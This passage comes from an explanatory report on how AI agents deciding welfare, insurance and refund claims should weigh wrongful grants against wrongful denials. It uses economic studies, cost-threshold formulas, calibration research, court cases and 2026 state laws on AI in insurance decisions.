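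The 60% is better read as a sign of a serious problem than as a precise rate, because refused applicants may exaggerate their illness to justify having applied. NBER's summary of the study reports some evidence against such exaggeration, since 18% of people receiving the benefit said they could work. The results also barely changed when the economists assumed that both the survey answers and the official decisions contained errors, as long as neither was biased, a condition a sceptic would dispute.

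The study also found that 73% of disabled applicants appealed after a first refusal, compared with 47% of applicants who were not disabled. A slow appeal does filter out some invalid claims, probably because waiting deters people who could be earning a wage in the meantime. But 27% of the disabled applicants also gave up after the first refusal.

A deployer can also reduce wrongful denials by making decisions more accurate. The economists designed a statistical rule for the first stage and estimated that it would reduce both errors, with wrongful awards falling from 29% to 18% and wrongful denials from 67% to 53%. The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, because they built it to predict the same survey answers they used to judge it. Still, a deployer should look for improvements like this before deciding which error to lean toward.

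More recently, Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, matched survey answers to official records and found that wrongful denials were more common among women. Women unable to work were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than men with similar health, jobs and backgrounds. Assessors judged the women more capable of working.

In an earlier paper, Low and Pistaferri modelled how people respond when the programme changes. In their model, a less strict programme improved overall welfare because it rejected fewer disabled people, even though it weakened the incentive to work. Rechecking recipients more often also helped by discouraging false applications. These results favour an agency that admits people fairly readily and checks again later. *Household self insurance and the value of disability insurance* (2022) points to a limit of the model, which covers single earners.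 A spouse's wages and the family's savings can reduce the harm of a refusal.

### What stricter rules did to food aid

Adults without children can generally get US food assistance, known as SNAP, for only three months in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. States suspended this rule after the 2008 recession and brought it back county by county. Cai, Kim and Leung (2026), in *Screening Out the Needy*, used the staggered return to measure the rule's effects in five states. They compared people aged 45 to 49, who had to comply, with people aged 50 to 55, who were exempt, in counties with and without the rule.

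The rule cut participation by 7% and had no detectable effect on employment or earnings. Participation fell by 6.5 percentage points among people poor enough to receive the maximum benefit, and by 2.2 points among the rest.

The study then asks whether the savings were worth it. Its assumptions imply roughly these monthly amounts for each recent recipient:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saving to the government | $7.16 |
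| Extra effort for people who stay on the programme | $9.07 |
| Benefits lost by people who leave, less the effort they are spared | $6.62 |

The lost benefits nearly cancel out the government's saving, as expected of a transfer. Most of the net loss is the extra effort made by people who kept their benefits. Participants lose $2.19 for each dollar the government saves, or $3.58 if losses to the poorest count double.

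Cai and colleagues had no direct measure of the extra effort, so they assumed two hours a month at the federal minimum wage. If the effort took one hour, the loss would still be about $1.56 per dollar saved. If it took no time, the loss would fall just below a dollar, and the case against the rule would depend on giving extra weight to the poor.

A more basic dispute is whether to count the people who left at all. In the standard economic model, someone who gives up a benefit over a little extra paperwork can't have valued it much, so they lose almost nothing by leaving. Excluding them reduces the loss to $1.27 per dollar. Cai and colleagues reply that some people can't comply however hard they try, because they can't find enough documented work or get officials to recognise an exemption. An agent that closes a file when a claimant stops answering relies on the standard model, usually without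 knowing whether the claimant placed little value on the benefit or was unable to comply.

Only some of these losses are wrongful denials. People who could have worked the required hours but didn't were no longer entitled to benefits under the rule. Others met the requirement or deserved an exemption but couldn't prove it, and the study doesn't report how many.

### Whose valuation should count

The calculations so far depend on how much weight each person's loss gets, and the people who set those weights have rarely had to claim a benefit. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how many extra wrongful rejections they would accept for a faster AI decision.

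On average, Americans would accept a 2.4-percentage-point rise in wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons would accept a 5-point rise. In both countries, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even in the UK study, which paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

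A third study asked 800 Americans to choose between two AI systems, so a general preference for human officials couldn't explain the answers. Claimants cared about accuracy nearly as much as everyone else did, but only about half as much about speed. People in need are therefore probably no more willing than others to accept mistakes in exchange for a quick answer. However, the claimants in the UK study were already receiving benefits, and people still waiting for a first payment might care more about speed.

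Among both groups surveyed in the UK, a higher rate of wrongful rejections was associated with a greater loss of trust in the government, and this link was stronger than the one between speed and trust. But Dong and colleagues didn't ask how many wrongful grants people would accept to prevent one wrongful rejection, which is the number a deployer most needs.

Claimants shouldn't set that number alone, since other people pay for most wrongful grants. It makes more sense to ask each group about the losses it knows. Claimants can say what a month without money does to them, and taxpayers or premium payers can say how much waste they will tolerate.

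### What a lopsided error profile can reveal

The deployer also has its own interests, and may hide them behind talk of balance. Cofone and Strandburg propose a test that outsiders can apply without seeing the software. If the system's errors tilt toward one kind, outsiders ask whether a good social reason explains the tilt. If none does, they have grounds to suspect that the deployer is serving itself. The deployer would then have to justify the tilt and disclose enough about the design for others to judge the explanation.

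Self-interest can lead an organization to refuse too much or grant too much. An agency may refuse too much because auditors notice improper payments more readily than wrongful denials, or because it bears the cost of each grant while the benefits go to others. A deployer that fears complaints may grant too much. A company spending someone else's money may do the same, as the employers suing UnitedHealth allege.

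A tilt toward one kind of error is a clue but doesn't prove anything by itself, because that error may cost more to prevent or the other may do more harm, as in food assistance. Cofone and Strandburg are more suspicious when the tilt differs between groups, especially if a disadvantaged group gets most of the harmful errors. The gap between disabled women and men would call for an explanation.

A weakness of the test is its assumption that random errors should produce a symmetric profile. When nine in ten claims are valid, an agent that only tries to minimize mistakes will usually grant most doubtful claims. It will then wrongly grant a much larger share of the invalid claims than it wrongly denies of the valid ones, even though self-interest plays no part. A fairer benchmark is the tilt implied by the deployer's own cost estimates, which anyone can calculate by converting those estimates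 into a grant threshold. The deployer has to publish the estimates before it sees the agent's results, or the comparison is meaningless.

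## Turning the costs into a rule for granting, denying and reviewing

Converting cost estimates into a grant threshold takes only a little algebra. Let G be the cost of a wrongful grant, D the cost of a wrongful denial and p the entitlement probability. If the agent grants the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × G. If it denies the claim, the expected cost is p × D. Granting is cheaper when (1 − p) × G is less than p × D, which rearranges to:

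p > G ÷ (G + D)

The agent should grant a claim when its probability of being valid is above the grant threshold, which is the cost of a wrongful grant divided by the sum of the costs of a wrongful grant and a wrongful denial. If a wrongful grant costs $100 and a wrongful denial costs $400, the threshold is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. The agent should then grant a claim with a 30% chance of being valid, because denying it would cost $120 on average and granting it only $70.

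Elkan (2001) gave the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan's main point is that it can be best to grant a claim that is probably invalid, or to deny one that is probably valid. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so a deployer that can't put a dollar figure on hardship can still use the rule if it can judge how many times worse one error is than the other.

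The costs can also vary from claim to claim. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a genuine payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. On these figures, the bank should approve a $50 payment if it is at least 77% sure it is genuine, but needs to be 98% sure for a $5,000 payment. The threshold rises because the possible loss grows while the annoyance stays at $20. With benefits, however, a larger claim usually means more hardship if the agent wrongly denies it. If G and D grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same.

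The cost of an error should be how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one on the same claim. A shop that counts $20 of goodwill as a gain from a correct refund, and again as a loss from a wrongful refusal, has counted it twice. Elkan also points out that if a wrong decision costs no more than the right one, the best policy is to make the same decision every time, so a payer that treats wrongful denials as savings would deny every claim.

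### When a review is worth its cost

Most deployers have a third option, which is to pay for a closer look. Suppose a review costs R and always finds the right answer. The agent should grant without review if the expected cost of granting, (1 − p) × G, is no more than R, and deny without review if p × D is no more than R. That gives two cutoffs:

- **Grant** if p is at least 1 − R ÷ G.
- **Deny** if p is at most R ÷ D.

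If a review costs $30 and the error costs are the same as before, the agent grants at 0.7 or above, denies at 0.075 or below, and sends everything in between to a reviewer.

| Entitlement probability | Expected cost of granting | Expected cost of denying | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $95 | $20 | $30 | Deny |
| 0.2 | $80 | $80 | $30 | Review |
| 0.5 | $50 | $200 | $30 | Review |
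| 0.8 | $20 | $320 | $30 | Grant |

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of cutoff for a language model that can either act or hand the case to a person. The model should act if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the cost of an error. With the costs used here, the agent needs to be at least 70% sure before it grants a claim and 92.5% sure before it denies one.

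A review is most valuable at the old grant threshold of 0.2, where granting and denying both have an expected cost of $80, so no review is worth more than $80. In general, the limit is G × D ÷ (G + D). Once R reaches that limit, the two cutoffs meet and the agent should go back to granting or denying by itself.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers also make mistakes. For *InsClaimBench*, four claims experts decided a sample of the test cases without seeing the reference answers, and got 96.8% of the payout decisions right. Paired experts agreed on about 91% of their individual judgments. The six language models got 74% to 80% of payout decisions right overall and 65% to 74% on medical claims. Expert review would therefore have corrected many of their errors. But the files were complete and computer-generated, and reviewers probably do worse on real files with missing or contradictory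 documents.

To allow for reviewers' mistakes, the deployer adds the expected cost of those mistakes to the price of the review. If reviewers wrongly deny a share *a* of valid claims and wrongly grant a share *b* of invalid ones, a review costs R + p × a × D + (1 − p) × b × G in total. The table shows how this changes the cutoffs in the $30 example if reviewers are equally likely to get valid and invalid claims wrong.

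| Reviewers' error rate | Deny at or below | Grant at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.075 | 0.70 |
| 3% | 0.084 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.46 |

The grant cutoff moves much more than the denial cutoff. Sending a probably valid claim to a careless reviewer exposes the claimant to a wrongful denial, so the agent should grant more claims without review. If reviewers err about 31% of the time, no claim is worth sending to them.

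Reviewers' accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule compares the model's chance of error on each case with the expert's chance of error at that moment. If a backlog raises reviewers' error rate from 3% to 10%, the agent should start granting the claims between 0.46 and 0.61 that it used to send to reviewers.

### A refund, a rehabilitation stay and an unemployment claim

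The following costs are assumptions, and a real deployer would need to estimate its own. The refund is for a $15 mug. A wrongful denial costs the customer $15 and causes another $15 in wasted time and lost business, and a review takes $12 of staff time. The rehabilitation claim is for one more week in a nursing home, at $3,000. Sending a patient home too early costs $12,000 on average, allowing for falls and readmissions, and a doctor's review costs $300. The unemployment claim is for $1,000, and a review costs $60. Its error costs are those worked out earlier for an honest mistake.

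| | Refund | Rehabilitation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grant (G) | $15 | $3,000 | $600 |
| Wrongful denial (D) | $30 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Review (R) | $12 | $300 | $60 |
| Most a review could be worth | $10 | $2,400 | $400 |
| Deny at or below | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Grant at or above | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the mug, review costs more than it could save, so the agent should grant the claim if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being valid and deny it otherwise. If the shop is worried that a forged receipt could work ten times before anyone notices, G rises to $150. The agent should then deny the claim if its chance of being valid is 0.4 or below, grant it at 0.92 or above, and send anything in between to staff.

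For the rehabilitation stay, the agent can deny the extra week by itself only if the patient has at most a 2.5% chance of being entitled to it. A forecast based on similar patients will rarely give a chance that low. If one in five of those patients needed to stay longer, the forecast alone gives this patient about a 20% chance of being entitled, so a doctor should look at the file.

The unemployment figures leave out the harm of waiting. Suppose a review takes three weeks and costs a claimant who is entitled to the money $200 in late fees and hardship. The expected cost of the review is then $60 + $200 × p, and the grant cutoff falls from 0.9 to about 0.68. A slow review is therefore hard to justify for a small doubt about someone's earnings. But if the doubt is about identity theft, where G was estimated earlier at $2,600, the cutoff is 0.91 even with the delay included.

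### How claimants' reactions change the probabilities

The entitlement probability depends partly on what share of all claims are valid. In the earlier example of 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, the odds that a claim is valid start at 9 to 1. Suppose one claim comes with an undated receipt, which is three times as common among invalid claims as among valid ones. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the entitlement probability is 0.75. If a wrongful grant costs $100 and a wrongful denial costs $400, granting the claim has an expected cost of $25. The agent should grant it, because denial has a higher expected cost and an accurate review costs $30.

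Now suppose people learn that the agent is lenient, and invalid claims rise from 100 to 300. The odds start at 900 to 300, or 3 to 1, and the undated receipt lowers them to 1 to 1, an entitlement probability of 0.5. The same claim should now go to a reviewer. Without a reviewer, the agent should still grant it, since 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.2.

An agent trained on the old mix of claims would keep estimating 0.75. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the estimates when the mix changes, so the deployer doesn't need to retrain the agent. The formula assumes that valid and invalid claims each look the same as before. That assumption fails if people making false claims learn to date their receipts, because a dated receipt is then weaker evidence.

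A strict agent can have a similar effect by driving away honest claimants, which makes the ones who remain look more suspicious. If demands for paperwork cause half of the 900 people with valid claims to give up, while all 100 invalid claims remain, the odds that a claim is valid start at 4.5 to 1. A claim with an undated receipt then has a 0.6 probability of being valid, which also calls for a review.

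Updating the probabilities doesn't settle whether the leniency was worthwhile. If the agent paid all 200 extra invalid claims, they would cost $20,000, as much as 50 wrongful denials. The deployer has to count that cost once, either when it compares policies or as part of G, as in the $600 figure for unemployment.

### Why the probabilities have to be right for each group

All these cutoffs assume that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it gives a 0.8 probability of being valid turn out to be valid. An agent can rank claims correctly without being calibrated. If it gave every claim half its true probability, the order would still be right, but it would deny many claims that it should grant.

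Good calibration overall can hide serious errors for one group. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 claims a 0.15 probability of being valid, and 150 of them are valid, so the estimate looks perfect. But 200 of the claims come from people with paper records that the agent reads badly, and 90 of those are valid. The true probability for that group is 0.45, and for everyone else it is 0.075.

If the agent can only grant or deny, and the threshold is 0.2, it denies all 1,000 claims. Given these costs, that is the right choice for the 800. For the 200, it causes 90 wrongful denials costing $36,000, whereas granting all 200 claims would have caused 110 wrongful grants costing $11,000. Lowering the threshold for everyone would be a poor remedy, because the agent would also grant the other 800 claims, of which only 60 are valid. The deployer needs to correct the estimates for people with paper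 records, or improve how the agent reads those records.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found errors that cancelled out in this way across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points when predicting loan approvals, and overestimated it by as much as 27 points when judging whether comments were toxic.

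How developers train a language model also affects its calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared two common training methods on small models. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching them. On a content-moderation task, the largest model was right about 88% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 89% after reinforcement learning. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 4 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after reinforcement learning. A deployer that picked the more accurate model would have less well-calibrated probabilities to put into the rule.

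Even a correct formula gives poor results if the confidence is too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models very hard exam questions and applied the equivalent threshold to the models' stated confidence. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost at least ten, and declining to answer scored zero. Every model scored higher under the threshold than when it chose for itself whether to answer, but all ten still averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

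A deployer can often correct the probabilities by comparing past estimates with known outcomes and adjusting future estimates accordingly. But the correction may not carry over to new kinds of claims. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adjusted the confidence of small open models using one set of trivia questions, then applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set. This worked worse than limiting the models to an answer or "I abstain".

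### Training neutrally and applying the costs afterwards

A developer could build the costs into the agent's training instead of applying them to its estimates. If a wrongful denial is four times as bad as a wrongful grant, the training could penalise it four times as heavily. Developers often do this, but *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that it can backfire.

Researchers trained image classifiers to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, and counted errors on pneumonia cases as 99 times as important as errors on any other class. They trained one version with that weighting. They trained the other without it, then adjusted its probabilities to reflect the weighting. When they scored both versions using the 99-to-1 weighting, the one trained with it had an average loss of 0.805, worse than the 0.749 for the one trained without it. The version trained without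 the weighting did better in all five training runs.

The adjustment afterwards was essential. Without it, the neutrally trained classifier did worse than the one trained with the penalty.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a classifier learns both how to tell cases apart and which answer to give. A heavy penalty on one kind of error moves the answers in the right direction but weakens the pressure to tell cases apart. If pneumonia cases are weighted 99 to 1, the best output for an X-ray with a 10% chance of showing pneumonia is about 92%. The best output is 99% when the chance is 50%, and 99.9% when it is 90%. Training changes the model to reduce the penalty, and learning to distinguish a 50% case from a 90% case now reduces it very little. Training with equal weights keeps those cases far apart, and the costs can be applied afterwards.

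The study is limited as evidence about claims because it used X-rays and everyday photographs and sorted them into many classes, whereas an agent often has only two choices. Earlier work by three of the four authors, on pneumonia alone and with two classes, found a similar but small effect. The final decisions also improved less than the probabilities did, and for two of the four lung and heart conditions tested, the decisions were no better on average.

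Research on records closer to a claims file gives mixed support. Developers often rebalance training data by duplicating rare cases or discarding common ones, which has much the same purpose as weighting. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing generally didn't help the models rank patients by risk, and it often made their probabilities much worse. They recommend training on the original data and moving the threshold instead.

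However, Liu (*The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, 2026) found that the harm depends on the method. In five datasets, including one on credit, discarding common cases raised the average calibration error from 5 percentage points to 19. Weighting the errors, which is closer to what Autor and colleagues tested, raised it only to 6 points and slightly improved the ranking. Weighted training may therefore do little harm when the agent faces a simple choice between granting and denying.

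Neutral training is still the better default for an agent that can ask for a review, because the rule needs real probabilities. An agent trained with a 99-to-1 penalty could score a claim at 0.99 when it has only an even chance of being valid, and a deployer that mistook the score for a probability would grant the claim without review. Keeping the relative harms of the two errors out of training, as Elkan recommended in 2001, also lets the deployer recalculate the cutoffs without retraining the agent if it later decides that it has underestimated the harm of a wrongful denial.

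## What to do with a claim while its validity is in doubt

The cutoffs in the last section determine when an agent should send a claim to a reviewer, but not who holds the money until the reviewer answers, which may take weeks. An agent with a doubtful claim can pay now and check later, hold the money, ask for more evidence, or pass the case to a person.

| What the agent does | Error it risks | Who waits | Can anyone undo the harm? |
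|---|---|---|---|
| Pays now, checks later | Wrongful grant | The payer | Partly, if the recipient can repay |
| Holds the money | Wrongful denial, for as long as the hold lasts | The claimant | Back pay restores the money but not a lost home |
| Asks for evidence | Wrongful denial of people who can't supply it or give up | The claimant | Yes, if the claimant comes back and the payer reopens the file |
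| Passes the case to a person | Whichever error the reviewer makes | The claimant, unless the payer pays in the meantime | Depends on who held the money |

A deployer has to decide how the agent should treat claimants who don't answer a request for evidence, even though asking seems the mildest of these options. Suppose a claim has an entitlement probability of 0.8, and 60% of entitled claimants answer a letter, compared with 40% of the others. If this claimant doesn't answer, the probability falls only to about 0.73, so an agent that closes the file for lack of a reply is denying a claim that is probably valid. A request is worth sending only if some possible answer would change the decision, and only after the agent has checked the records the payer already has.

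### Paying while the check is under way

A payer can also combine these options by making a provisional payment while a person reviews the case, then recovering the money if the claim fails. US debit card rules work this way when a bank needs more time to investigate.

Paying during the review is better than holding the money when p, the probability that the claim is valid, is above L ÷ (L + H). Here H is the harm that waiting does to an entitled claimant, and L is the harm from provisional money that goes to someone who isn't entitled and is never recovered. This threshold has the same form as the grant threshold.

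In the unemployment example, a three-week review cost $60 and waiting did $200 of harm to an entitled claimant. Suppose the agency pays $500 during those weeks and recovers half of it when a claim fails. A $1,000 wrongful grant counted as $600 of harm in the last section, so the unrecovered $250 counts as $150. The agency should pay during the review if p is above 150 ÷ 350, or 0.43.

| Entitlement probability | Best choice |
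|---|---|
| 0.06 or below | Deny |
| 0.06 to 0.43 | Hold the money and review |
| 0.43 to 0.87 | Pay and review |
| 0.87 or above | Grant without review |

Without provisional payments, the agent would grant every claim above 0.68 without checking it, because the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefit of the check. Paying people during the review lets the agency check more claims without leaving them short of money.

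If the agency suspects identity theft, it will probably recover nothing from a wrongful payment, and the $500 counts as $1,300 of harm. It should hold the money unless it is at least 87% sure that the claimant is genuine. Holding payment therefore suits doubts about the claimant's identity much better than doubts about last year's earnings.

### Two Supreme Court cases on who should wait

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to due process requires a hearing before welfare payments stop. New York City had been stopping payments to people it thought ineligible and offering them a full hearing only afterwards. An eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting, and having to find food and rent makes it harder to contest the decision. The Court accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime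 and would rarely get the money back. Justice Brennan, quoted by Ho and colleagues, wrote that public assistance "is not mere charity" but a way to promote the general welfare.

Justice Black objected in dissent that if agencies can't easily stop payments, they will investigate more before starting them, and some needy people will never receive benefits. His objection also applies to AI agents. A deployer that makes payments hard to stop should also set a deadline for the first decision, or the agent may just become stricter about starting them.

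Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed the claimant's interest in the money, the risk of error under the existing procedure, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the public. Disability benefits aren't based on financial need, so the Court thought George Eldridge was less likely than a welfare recipient to be destitute. His case also depended mostly on medical reports, which an official can judge on paper more easily than a witness's honesty. And he would get back pay if he won.

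These considerations closely match the terms in the formula. The claimant's interest is the harm of waiting, the second consideration covers the reviewer's accuracy and the probability that the claim is valid, and the public burden includes the cost of the review and any money the government can't recover.

The Court's estimate of the harm was doubtful even in the case before it. Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his family's furniture to repossession. The evidence on errors was also unclear. The two sides offered reversal rates of 58.6% and 3.3%, but the first was a share of appealed decisions and the second a share of all decisions. Confusion over denominators also affects today's figures.

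Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't weigh the risk of error without measuring it, so due process should require agencies to test their automated systems against human staff. The Court has not adopted this reading of *Mathews*. Both cases concerned people already receiving government benefits. They generally don't bind shops or private insurers, and the Court has never settled how far they protect first-time applicants.

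### Software that can approve but not deny

Under approve-only automation, software can grant a claim by itself but must leave every denial to a person. Wisconsin's unemployment agency tried this during the pandemic. It had hired more than 1,300 people and still had a backlog of 770,000 claims. Working with Google, it trained a model on past decisions to score claims on hold. The software could release a hold or leave it for staff, and officials stressed that it didn't deny anyone.

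The tool released 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021, which Ho and colleagues estimate was less than a quarter of all the holds the agency released in that period, although officials credited it with clearing the backlog in a month. State auditors reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% and criticised the agency for not monitoring accuracy after the initial tests.

If those errors were all mistaken releases, about 73% of the releases in the worst week were right. With the invented unemployment costs, that is just high enough to justify skipping a three-week review when the doubt is about earnings, but far too low when it is about identity. Because 73% is an average, some individual releases were much riskier. Approve-only automation guards against wrongful denials, so a deployer has to watch closely for mistaken releases.

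Canada's immigration department uses a similar arrangement for visitor visas. Its software sorts applications and can find a routine applicant eligible, but an officer must still check admissibility, and only officers can refuse. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe this system as triage by risk level, and also describe Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that condenses files for officers. Immigration lawyers complained that officers relied on Chinook's summaries and on standard refusal templates, so refusals seemed unconnected to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook isn't AI and makes no decisions.

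Some insurers do the same with simple claims. The US home insurer Lemonade pays some within seconds, and staff handle the ones its software can't settle. Medicaid agencies also automate many approvals, and by May 2024, 48 states could decide at least some applications in real time.

Approve-only automation isn't always clearly legal. In a 2021 letter, the US Department of Labor told states that automated systems may not make findings of fraud or overpayment, the kind of decision that MiDAS had made in Michigan. But the letter also reserved all decisions on unemployment eligibility for civil servants, which, read literally, includes approvals. An earlier handbook had allowed automated decisions where the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Wisconsin's auditors advised the state to get written assurance from the department.

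### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Under California's 2024 health insurance law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law restricts who may deny or modify a request but lets other staff approve one, so it appears to permit automatic approval. It doesn't cover refusals on other grounds, such as a lapsed policy.

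Seven more states passed laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Three were in force by early December.

| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | Decisions must reflect the patient's own circumstances, and insurers must disclose AI use | 1 October 2026 |
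| Colorado | A qualified professional must review a medical-necessity denial before it goes out | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | No coverage decision may rest solely on AI, and a licensed provider must approve denials | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Reviewers must use independent medical judgement for denials | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | A person must review any decision to pay a bill at a cheaper code | 1 January 2028 |

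Small differences in wording matter. Iowa's rule applies only to unfavourable decisions, but Georgia's, as RISE summarises it, applies to coverage decisions in general, so an insurer there should check whether it can still approve requests automatically. Where a law bans AI only as the "sole basis" for a denial, a reviewer's quick signature may be enough to comply. Utah is stricter, because a reviewer can't rely solely on "recommendations from any other source", according to the National Law Review. Arizona's 2025 law similarly requires an independent review before a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes an Oklahoma proposal that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgement.

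Many patients fall outside these state laws. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, which since 2024 have required them to consider individual circumstances and have a clinician review denials. Employers' plans come under ERISA, a federal law that overrides much state law and gives patients few remedies, as Monahan (2026) notes in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*.

### When the unapproved cases become a queue

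Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a day, of which 900 are valid. Its software approves 690 of the valid claims and 10 of the invalid ones, and leaves 300 for staff. If staff can decide 250 a day, the queue grows by 50 a day. After 60 working days it contains 3,000 claims, and a new claim sent to staff waits 12 working days. The software has denied no claims, but 70% of those it sends to the queue are valid.

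Staff may also take longer on each case, because the software has taken the easy ones. Hiring more people doesn't help quickly. When California's unemployment agency took on extra staff early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times longer because experienced workers had to train the new ones.

Medicare's WISeR experiment, which also leaves every denial to a clinician, had the long delays described earlier. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the experiment "horrendous". Das and colleagues found that the official impact assessment of Canada's visa system doesn't adequately account for the harm of waiting.

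California's law gives an insurer five business days to decide an ordinary request, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. The time runs from when the insurer receives the information it reasonably needs and has asked for, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 1367.01*. An agent could therefore postpone the deadline by repeatedly requesting more documents, although the law lets insurers ask only for what is reasonably necessary.

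### What human reviewers add

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on people supervising a customer service agent. It covered 647 workers at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, in August 2024. Taobao randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent on standardised problems while handling other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

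The agent started 11,069 chats, and people took over in 65% of them. The table compares these chats with similar ones that people handled from the start.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
| A person took over after software flagged a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
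| A person stepped in before any flag | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| A person took over after software flagged frustration | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |

(The paper prints different figures for length, such as 65% shorter for the AI alone, because it reads logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.)

Human workers could rescue a chat when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, but did badly once the customer was angry. Wang and colleagues partly blame the workers, who sent about nine messages after taking over a chat with an angry customer, compared with ten in other rescues, and looked less actively for a solution. In the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this to learned helplessness, in which workers stop trying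 when they expect to fail.

That explanation is plausible, but the difference in effort is small and the comparison is probably unfair to the workers. Taobao randomised the workers, but not which customers were angry. The researchers matched angry customers with others who had similar problems and histories, but many of those others were presumably calm. Some of the angry customers would have been hard to satisfy even if a person had answered first.

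The study measured ratings and repeat contacts, so it can't show whether customers got the refunds they were owed. The agent dates from 2024, and a current one would probably need human help less often. Still, a deployer shouldn't rely on customers' frustration as the signal for handing over to a human, because it comes late and a customer who politely accepts a wrongful denial never shows it.

How reviewers are paid may also matter. Taobao's workers normally earned a bonus for quality, but Taobao paid them only by volume for chats that the agent could handle. A claims reviewer paid per case has the same incentive to sign off quickly.

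Reviewers can also trust software too little. After Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare food assistance renewals, decisions took longer on average. Officials thought poorly trained workers distrusted the bot and repeated its work. Reviewers may trust software too much in Nevada, where Google's software drafts recommendations on unemployment appeals, reportedly cutting decision time from several hours to five minutes. Officials say a person reviews each recommendation, but a former Labor Department official worried that staff under pressure to clear a backlog would just tick a box. Five minutes is enough to check a simple case, but probably not a long hearing transcript.

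Backlogs reduce the quality of decisions even without AI. The share of state unemployment decisions that passed a federal quality audit fell from over 80% before the pandemic to below 60% soon after it began.

A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone reviewed the claim. California makes it slightly stronger by requiring a denial sent to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. A deployer can go further by having reviewers record their own view of some cases before they see the agent's, and by mixing in test cases with known answers. Signing a wrongful denial planted as a test shows that a reviewer isn't reviewing the claims. Cigna's doctors, who allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, might have failed such a test.

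### Caps, deadlines and what happens when time runs out

Under the Medicaid rules described earlier, a late decision counts as a denial, so the patient can appeal but is left without the service. In California, the insurer must explain the delay and give an expected date, and the regulator can fine the insurer, but the patient still waits. A provisional payment shifts the cost of the delay to the payer, which is usually the only party that can shorten the delay.

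The limits below are starting points for the three claims in the last section, and a deployer should adjust them to its own costs.

| | $15 refund | Week of rehabilitation | Unemployment benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| While in doubt | Decide at once, since a review costs too much | Keep paying for care day by day | Pay one week at a time |
| Cap | Staff check after three refunds on similar evidence | Days until the decision | Three weekly payments before a supervisor looks |
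| Time limit | Same day | 72 hours | 21 days |
| If time runs out | Refund | Care continues and a senior clinician takes the case | Payments continue, unless the doubt is about identity |

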